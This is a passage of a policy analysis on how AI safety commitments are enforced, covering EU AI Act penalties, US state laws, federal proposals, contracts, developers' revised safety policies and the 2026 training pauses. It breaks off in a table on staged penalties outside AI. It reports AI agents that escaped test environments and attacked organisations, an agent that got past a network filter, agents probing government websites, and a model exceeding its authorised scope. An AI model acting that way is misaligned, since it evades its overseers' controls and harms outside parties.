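In July 2026 the EU added a daily charge for noncompliance. *Article 75c*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, lets the AI Office charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to make an ordered correction or keep a binding commitment. The charge applies only to systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these include systems built by the same company as their underlying model. OpenAI could therefore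 face a daily charge over ChatGPT, but Article 101, which covers the model behind it, has no daily rate.

The EU has missed some of its own deadlines under the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The EU therefore postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

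California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, they send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

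SB 53 makes a developer's own safety promises legally binding, but the developer can still change them as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A developer that expects to miss a milestone in its framework could therefore weaken the milestone beforehand, and a vague framework is hard to violate.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The attorney general again brings the case, and the penalty is staged in only two steps, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315.

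Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 deal more with the people who check AI systems than with penalties for developers. As introduced, SB 813 would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules on their independence.

The table applies the maximum penalties to a company with steady revenue of $47 billion a year.

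| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Size for this company | Increase for repetition or delay | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 101, for general-purpose models | European Commission | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.41 billion, or 11 days of revenue | No fixed steps; duration affects the amount | In force; enforcement began on 2 August |
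| EU Article 99, for banned practices | Mainly national authorities | 7 percent of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | $3.29 billion, or 26 days of revenue | No fixed steps | In force |
| EU Article 75c, for continuing failures over some AI systems | AI Office | 5 percent of average daily turnover, per day | $6.4 million a day, or 72 minutes of revenue | Grows every day | Added in July |
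| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes of revenue | No fixed steps; severity affects the amount | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | 11 minutes of revenue, then 34 | One step up after the first violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### What the fines cost a growing company

Three percent of a year's revenue is about 11 days' worth (0.03 × 365 = 10.95), but only if revenue is stable. Article 101 uses turnover "in the preceding financial year", which can be much smaller than current revenue for a company that is growing fast. If revenue has multiplied by g since that year, the maximum fine in days of current revenue is:

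10.95 / g

For a company whose revenue has doubled, the maximum fine is about five and a half days of current revenue. If revenue has grown from $10 billion to $47 billion in a year, the maximum is $300 million, which the company now earns in just over two days.

Article 101 doesn't specify whether the preceding year is the one before the breach or the one before the Commission's decision. If it is the one before the decision, as in EU competition cases, waiting a year to decide would raise the maximum fine for the same developer from $300 million to $1.41 billion. But the developer would also have had an extra year to profit from the breach.

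The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* describes the base for fines as the turnover of the whole group, which can make it much larger for a developer that belongs to a big company. A fine on Google DeepMind could therefore take into account Alphabet's advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable parent company.

Even the maximum fine may not satisfy the deterrence condition. In the three-step illustration, a miss was worth $1 billion to the company, and deterring it took a penalty of at least $2 billion. A fine of 3 percent of turnover reaches that amount only if turnover is at least about $67 billion. If turnover is $47 billion, the Commission would have to impose the maximum fine for at least 71 percent of misses. Under SB 53, California would have to prove 1,000 separate violations to take away the $1 billion gain, even if it caught every miss.

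Article 75c's daily charge comes closer to deterring delay. For a company with $47 billion in turnover, it can reach $6.4 million, more than the $5.5 million that a day's delay was worth in the illustration. That is enough to deter delay if the AI Office always collects the charge, but not if it does so only half the time. After 219 days, the charges would equal the maximum fine under Article 101. They begin only on a date that the AI Office sets in a decision, so they do not cover earlier delay.

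These comparisons leave out damage to a company's reputation and the cost of fighting a case. A formal finding could also help people who later sue the company. State fines might matter more for those reasons than for their size.

### European enforcement so far

Borak reported on 26 August 2026 that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). This was its first regulatory step under the Act. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered model safety and security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

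In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked real organisations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. The Commission received their answers on 24 November.

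The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. It has not fined either company.

The case could depend on whether the Act covers models in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Under that interpretation, a developer with weak containment might face no consequence until a model escaped. Bloomberg's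 sources suggested a broader argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

If the European Commission opens a case, it will follow the rules in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which the company can ask to extend. The company can also challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

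The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the breach, or of the day it ends if it is continuing or repeated. Investigative steps restart the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court. These limits let the Commission pursue an old breach after a developer has released several newer models, but they don't ensure a quick penalty. In December the Commission had held its powers for four months, too short a time to conclude that they don't work. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the most dangerous period of development could last only 18 months at full speed, and about five months have already passed since the Hugging Face attack, which could lead to a case.

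The European Commission may also hesitate to impose a large fine if it expects the US government to retaliate. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal investigations could raise tensions with the United States.

### Restricting a model

Besides imposing fines, the Commission can request under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. It can fine a provider that ignores one of these requests.

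The European Commission can evaluate a model to establish whether a measure is necessary. Its regulation allows it to request access to the model's weights and source code, and potentially to everything the provider's employees can see. It can also require the provider to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Unlike METR's access at Anthropic, the Commission's access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, because a provider that refuses risks a fine.

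These powers let the Commission move from information requests to evaluations, mandatory changes and fines. The steps become increasingly severe, much like those in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but have no fixed dates or sizes. Officials decide when to move up and may skip steps. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the European market before it opens formal proceedings. This requires a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act, and preliminary evidence of a breach.

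Losing access to the EU market could cost a company more than a fine. A company with $47 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose about $26 million a day under a complete ban on its EU sales. After eight weeks, the loss would exceed the maximum fine of $1.41 billion. That would be a strong threat to a company that needs revenue to pay for its data centres.

A European sales ban would do little to slow research. The developer could use the chips that had served European customers to build stronger models, and use those models internally in the United States. Its rivals would gain customers. A ban is well suited to keeping a dangerous model from the European public, but it is a poor substitute for a halt to training.

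Article 93 also lets the Commission make milestones legally binding for a particular company. If a provider of one of the most advanced models offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that no further action is necessary. It can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its promise. A provider could, for example, promise to complete a security upgrade within 60 days and accept a limit on internal use of the model until then. The Act doesn't require such dates or stages. The provider has to offer them, though one facing a large fine would have a reason to do so.

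### Who could block a release under federal proposals

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint for a federal law, focuses more on who can stop a developer than on fines. The law would cover companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would publish a safety framework covering five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, offensive hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

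State laws already require safety frameworks, but ARI objects that these laws don't ensure the frameworks are good enough. Its blueprint would assess whether a developer follows its framework separately from whether the framework meets a federal minimum standard. Accredited private firms might eventually help assess compliance with the framework, but the government would always decide whether the framework meets the standard and would impose every binding consequence. Each update of the federal standard would have to provide at least as much safety as the last, which would prevent developers from weakening a milestone as they can under SB 53.

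In an emergency, a small number of senior officials could order a halt to a model's development, internal use or release, or order its recall. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence that severe harm was already happening or imminent.

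Each framework would have to specify when development or deployment stops. ARI suggests that an ordinary dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate should halt further work until someone resolves it. Developers would then gain nothing by prolonging the dispute, but the law would need a deadline for settling it. ARI gives a fixed limit for emergency orders but none for these halts.

Two developers' proposals from June 2026 take different positions on blocking a release.

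| Proposal | Power to block a release | What a miss costs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None for the federal testing centre, CAISI; a developer could also proceed if testing ran late | Publication of the findings and possible liability; other consequences unspecified |
| Anthropic | The government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests | The loss of the release |
| ARI | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court; also a halt under the developer's own framework | A halt, and penalties without stated amounts |

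A developer whose release is blocked loses sales and time, which probably matter more to it than a fine. But only ARI's halt could also stop the developer from using the model internally to build a stronger one.

ARI would also require confidential reports every quarter on how far AI has automated the company's research, and a further report within four business days of any major change. Companies would pay penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone or for honest mistakes they correct. Whether the penalties would deter lying depends on their size, which the blueprint doesn't specify. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

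According to ARI, the Trump administration already regularly blocks frontier releases using criteria it has not specified. A developer whose release is blocked this way may not know which standard it failed to meet. Published standards and quick court review would make these decisions more predictable, even if the power to block stayed the same.

### Enforcement by contract

Contracts can attach consequences to a milestone without new legislation. An investor could withhold part of its funding until a verifier confirmed that the safety work was finished. An insurer could refuse to cover a model that had not been independently reviewed, and a cloud provider could reserve the right to suspend training. Customers could make supervision a condition of buying.

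*Who Can Say No?* proposes using these relationships to support a supervisor inside each laboratory. A pooled fund would pay the supervisor, so no laboratory would pay for its own scrutiny. Concerns would go to a named senior person, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor could stop a training run above a set amount of compute, the release of a model above a set level of capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed environment. The independent body doesn't exist yet. The only immediate step the paper proposes for laboratories is to publish information about their decisions and who can stop them.

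The case for voluntary adoption depends on customer demand. Banks and hospitals have to justify decisions they make with AI, so they may prefer a supplier that can show who checked the model and who could have stopped it. If buyers reward supervision, the first laboratory to accept it could gain sales, though the paper acknowledges that this won't happen automatically. The argument is weaker for dangers inside a laboratory, because a hospital that buys a reliable diagnostic tool has little reason to investigate how the developer uses a more powerful unreleased model.

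Investors may be reluctant to enforce commitments. The paper suggests that large funds should care about risk across all the companies they own, not just the profits of one developer. But it also argues that investors are betting on speed and will not let the companies slow down. It cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. Cloud providers that expect payments on that scale would lose money by suspending a customer. Some also develop competing models, which gives them a competitive reason to suspend a customer.

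A developer's alternatives limit how much a contract can cost it. Suppose an investor withholds $2 billion after a missed milestone. If another investor would provide the money on terms that cost the developer an extra $100 million, the developer loses $100 million, not $2 billion. The threat is stronger when the developer has few alternatives or when all of them impose the same condition. Withholding compute may therefore be more effective than withholding money, since few companies can supply a large data centre at short notice. However, a developer that owns its data centres can avoid the condition.

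A party with the power to enforce a safety condition can also choose not to. An investor, for example, could waive the condition to protect the value of its shares, even if the public would be worse off. To guard against this, drafters could give an independent body the right to enforce the condition, or require its consent to any waiver. They would also need to be careful with large contractual fines, because American courts generally won't enforce a payment meant to punish a breach rather than compensate for it. Withholding money or compute that the developer has not yet earned avoids much of that problem.

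A laboratory facing a costly stop may prefer to leave the agreement, so *Who Can Say No?* recommends that the contract specify what happens if a company withdraws, restructures or evades its terms. Such provisions could make leaving more expensive, but they can't bind a developer that never signed. The paper relies on licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions, all imposed by law, for developers that are unwilling. It presents contracts as a way to build expertise while legislators write those rules.

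Stops on training and release would also put the first developer to accept them at a disadvantage, so the paper proposes that they take effect only after a set number of developers have signed. With five frontier developers, requiring all five to sign would let any one of them block the stops. Requiring only three would make the threshold easier to reach, but the other two could continue without limits.

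## Voluntary commitments and their record

Frontier developers have been publishing and revising voluntary safety policies for more than three years, long enough to see how the promises change under pressure. Anthropic has the longest record, with nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

### From a pause pledge to public goals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to pause whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up with its models. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the time welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called this pledge perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and wrote that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the commitment. The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, made any duty to delay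 depend on competitors, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps that condition.

| Version | Promise about stopping | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Whenever the company's ability to scale outstrips its ability to follow the safety procedures |
| 2.2, May 2025 | "Not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm | Unless safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels |
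| 3.0, February 2026 | To "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, with a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | Other cases are at the company's discretion |

Anthropic had already loosened some terms after missing them. In October 2024 it disclosed several lapses from the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy mentioned.

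Anthropic faced no penalty for missing its evaluation deadline by three days. It then doubled the interval between evaluations to six months, because the shorter one had led to rushed work, and dropped the fixed buffer, because it could not confidently predict one with its methods. Both reasons are plausible, and the company reported the lapses itself. But a consequence schedule would have increased the penalty for the next miss rather than extending the deadline.

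Anthropic attributes the larger change in 2026 to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing its models. At that level of capability, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the results. It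 expects to lead the industry but does not guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

### The condition about a significant lead

Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is ahead of competitors applies only if it has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then has to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can. The duty ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

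The duty in this clause begins only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" about its competitors, but a change in Anthropic's belief is enough to end it. The policy doesn't specify how many months count as a significant lead.

A delay also shrinks the lead that justifies it. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead, considers a lead of more than two months significant, and pauses development while its rivals continue at full speed. The duty to delay would expire after about four months, even if the safety work was unfinished.

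The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing scale ordinarily grew by a factor of 9 each year, it would have to grow by a factor of about 81.

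In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if the overall pace of progress stayed constant or slowed, even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The company wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it acknowledges is difficult to define. Under this reading, a model could do a large share of the research without triggering the clause if something else, such as a shortage of chips, held progress back.

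The other duty to delay applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, highly capable models can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed their protections. If even one competitor is close behind and careless, neither duty applies, although a voluntary pause would be hardest in that kind of race.

### What happens when Anthropic misses a goal

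The policy's dated milestones are now in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy. Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". If it misses a goal, it has to discuss the failure in the next of its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. A missed goal does not trigger a pause, a loss of compute or any other fixed consequence.

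The company can change the goals too, though it promises to try not to make them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. An outsider may struggle to tell that apart from a sensible change of priorities, and the first months produced examples of both success and revision:

- By April 2026 Anthropic had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects and completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.
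- On 5 May it decided not to set a follow-up goal on data retention. It was starting a major project on the subject but, according to Anthropic (2026) in its list of changes, thought that other internal processes would create enough pressure without a public deadline.
- It also changed its goals for the moonshot projects. Anthropic (2026) explained in that month's Roadmap that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one to two years. It still planned to complete the first phase of that work.
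- It finished a goal for testing its own safeguards on 6 October, almost three months before the target date of 1 January 2027, as Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records.

Anthropic decided for itself whether it had met each goal. The policy requires an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published a Roadmap and reported its failures without assessing whether the goals were worth setting.

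### The argument over the rewrite

The fullest defence of the change comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the original idea, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written in a personal capacity, he said the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safety, try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that the policies had always allowed for changes if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments.

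Karnofsky cites Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, as evidence that a policy can create urgency. The old policy required strong protection against people who might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons. This took cooperation among researchers, engineers, sales staff and outside companies that host the models, many of whom had other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without the policy.

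In this account, the next set of safeguards had the opposite effect. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within about two years their models would reach capabilities that called for protection against state-backed theft. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without slowing development drastically, possibly for years. The goal was too remote to help anyone plan. Staff also felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model had not reached those capabilities, because admitting that it had could force a damaging pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also lists this incentive among the justifications for the change.

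Karnofsky also does not expect a pause by one company to alarm the world into acting. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could no longer show convincingly that one of its models posed little weapons-related risk. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused while the evidence was this unclear might seem to be raising a false alarm, and Karnofsky thinks some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

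In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the new policy contains "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, but it also decides what counts as a good argument. Mowshowitz doesn't object to aspirational goals, but thinks they should come with some firm commitments.

Critics also dispute what developers originally promised. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader cited an early description of if-then commitments under which developers would delay "if needed" until their protections were ready. The reader argued that it would be strange if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Anthropic described its pledge as unilateral, which supports the critics. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that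 it had made a binding commitment.

The point about distorted risk assessments is the strongest part of the defence, but it is as much an argument against letting a company judge itself as against the pause. An outside verifier would have less reason to overlook a dangerous capability, however much the finding hurt the developer. The jailbreak example doesn't show that public goals work equally well without the threat of delay, because Anthropic achieved that protection while its policy could still delay a model. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from everyone in the company knowing that leadership supported the goal. Under the new policy, the remaining incentives are embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews, which Karnofsky concedes are weaker than the prospect of having to stop training.

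### Release clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have also made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. *Silent Revision* notes that Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical threshold without comparable protection. The framework requires OpenAI to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

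Google DeepMind's provision, added in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, is less direct. It allows the company to consider marginal risk when deciding whether to deploy a model. Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what competitors' models already make possible.

Anthropic also allows arguments from marginal risk but makes them harder to use. If such an argument is a major part of a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the Risk Report. When Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high, it must also compare its models and protections with those of competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

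Each of these provisions is reasonable for a company acting alone, but the least careful developer could trigger them all at once and in effect set the minimum for the others. If a fourth developer released a powerful model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own safeguards to just above that developer's level. Google DeepMind could argue that its next model adds less danger than it would have before the release. Anthropic would no longer be obliged to match its competitors, because not all of them would still have strong safety measures.

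Judging models by their marginal risk makes this easier to justify than it should be. If five developers' models each give attackers an independent 10 percent chance of success in a year, the chance of at least one success is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). Withdrawing one model would lower this to 34 percent, so each company could claim to add only about 7 percentage points. If instead the same attackers could succeed equally well with any of the models, withdrawing one would change nothing, and every company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero even though the five together had created the whole danger.

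A release clause could limit the damage by loosening only the safeguard the rival lacks, for a fixed period such as 90 days, and only after an outside evaluator has confirmed the facts. None of the three companies has promised all of this.

### What studies of the record have found

Developers don't always tell readers when they change their commitments. *Silent Revision* measured how often this happens by comparing successive versions of company safety frameworks with each company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. It traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of versions. A change counted as material if it affected a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence.

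In the eight pairs for which the company had published an account of the changes, readers could not use that account to fully identify 252 of the 392 material changes (64 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 59 to 69). This strict count includes changes that the company mentioned only by general type, without specifying what had changed or in which direction. The accounts gave no indication of 118 changes (30 percent).

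The table gives the results for the three companies with release clauses.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified in the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56 percent |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67 percent |
| OpenAI, trial version to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57 percent |
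| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75 percent |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48 percent |

Across all 12 pairs, companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75 percent) of the 306 existing commitments that they changed materially. They also added 173 commitments, so those 230 made up just under half of all material changes. Every commitment counts equally in these figures, although a new reporting duty may matter much less than a lost promise to pause.

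Companies' accounts of their changes also failed to fully identify 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone hid the changes, because the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what is new. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI substantially accelerating progress, "e.g. 2x", relative to 2020–2024 rates. The new version removed both the number and the years, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. This small edit would make the threshold much harder for a verifier to apply.

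These numbers depend on a good deal of judgment. One researcher designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and Claude models did the first round of coding and the later checks. No second person coded the changes independently, and Claude's developer is one of the companies under study. The models often disagreed about whether an announcement was full or partial. Counting by section instead of by individual commitment lowers the strict figure from 64 to 49 percent. The finding that weakening was more common than strengthening is more reliable, since it changed little when other models coded a sample.

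The study recommends requiring developers by law to list every material change to their frameworks and its direction, so that a regulator can see when a developer has loosened a milestone. California already requires developers to justify material changes, but a developer can justify a revision in general terms and leave out most of what changed. Anthropic has published marked-up versions of five of its eight revisions, but not of the rewrite that removed its pause pledge.

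*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies' public conduct against the eight commitments they had made in 2023. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, though some may have had better security than they disclosed, because the scoring relied on public information. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors changes to AI companies' policies, found that 10 of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fallen short of them.

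### OpenAI's compute pledge

Whether OpenAI has kept its 2023 promise to give safety research 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then is still in dispute. The pledge covers four years, until 2027, so the company could argue that it still has time. A pledge with yearly amounts and published accounts would have revealed any shortfall much sooner.

The promise was also worded as 20 percent of OpenAI's 2023 compute, so as its compute grew, the company could keep the promise in full while devoting a shrinking share to safety. If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the promised amount would be only 1.25 percent of the total after two years and less than 0.1 percent after four.

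### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence that companies will hold back voluntarily comes from the months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical threshold, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. According to Axios, OpenAI announced later that month a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

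Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. It later reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI ended that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. At the end of the month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

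The table sets out what might have caused each decision.

| Decision | Prior commitment | Incident or test result | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in August | Probably contributed: its framework requires a halt at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards | The Hugging Face attack | Possible, since the attack was already public |
| Anthropic's pause | Unlikely: the delay clauses in version 3.4 depend on competitors, not incidents | The breaches during testing | Possible, since the breaches were already public |
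| OpenAI's pause in September | Unclear | The agent's escape, and perhaps the earlier probing of government sites | Likely greater, after a Senate inquiry and public calls to slow down |
| The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Poor results in internal tests | The same |

Each of these decisions followed an incident or a bad test result. Only the August work on Astra comes close to fitting the pattern of an if-then commitment, and even there the attack would have been reason enough to stop. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, so the threshold led to tighter controls and restricted access rather than a long halt.

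The pauses are still evidence that a developer in a race will sometimes slow down voluntarily. Both companies lost time by pausing, and no law required them to do it. But each company chose how long its pause would last and what would end it. Most of the pauses also came after something had gone wrong, whereas a safety milestone is meant to ensure that protections are ready beforehand.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

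The newest voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, includes dates. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks that each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest.

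The Accord leaves most of the details to the companies. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, which also reports that the heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the White House meeting without signing.

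Officials met representatives of the six companies on 3 December and set dates for parts of the Accord. CNA (2026) quotes the White House statement, which uses stronger wording for some milestones than for others.

| Deadline | Milestone | Strength of the promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Agreed | The auditor's access, independence and right to publish |
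| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including monitoring of models' alignment in critical areas | Agreed | When the controls themselves must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | "Committed" | What the minimum is, and whether it is the same for every company |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | The companies "will aim" to do this | Whether the committee must publish its findings |

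All four deadlines concern process, so they should be easy to check and fairly easy to meet. Anthropic had already named Accenture as an outside evaluator, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations in November, so both may have had little left to do to meet the auditing milestone. A company could also announce a process on 31 December and have no working controls for months. Still, the dates give the public something specific to ask about, which the original Accord did not.

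CNA reports no consequence for missing any of the deadlines. The only body with a stated role in judging compliance is a committee of each company's own board, and that committee's meeting is the one milestone the companies merely aim to reach. The government could follow up in a report due from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. The Force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), which puts the report around 1 February, the day after the last deadline. If the report included even a short public list of which companies had met which deadlines, the Accord would have an outside check, though still no penalty.

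## How staged penalties have worked outside AI

Banks, governments, corporate bond issuers, and power plants have faced staged or automatic penalties for years. The four regimes below were all binding law or contract, and their records show whether anyone applied the penalties and what followed.

| Regime | Trigger | Steps | Who can soften or stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank capital rules | A bank's capital falls below set ratios | A plan to raise capital, then tighter restrictions, then closure | Regulators choose some of the measures, but they have to act |
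| EU budget rules | A government fails to correct a deficit above 3 percent of GDP | A recommendation with a deadline, then formal notice and possible fines | Ministers of the member states, by vote |
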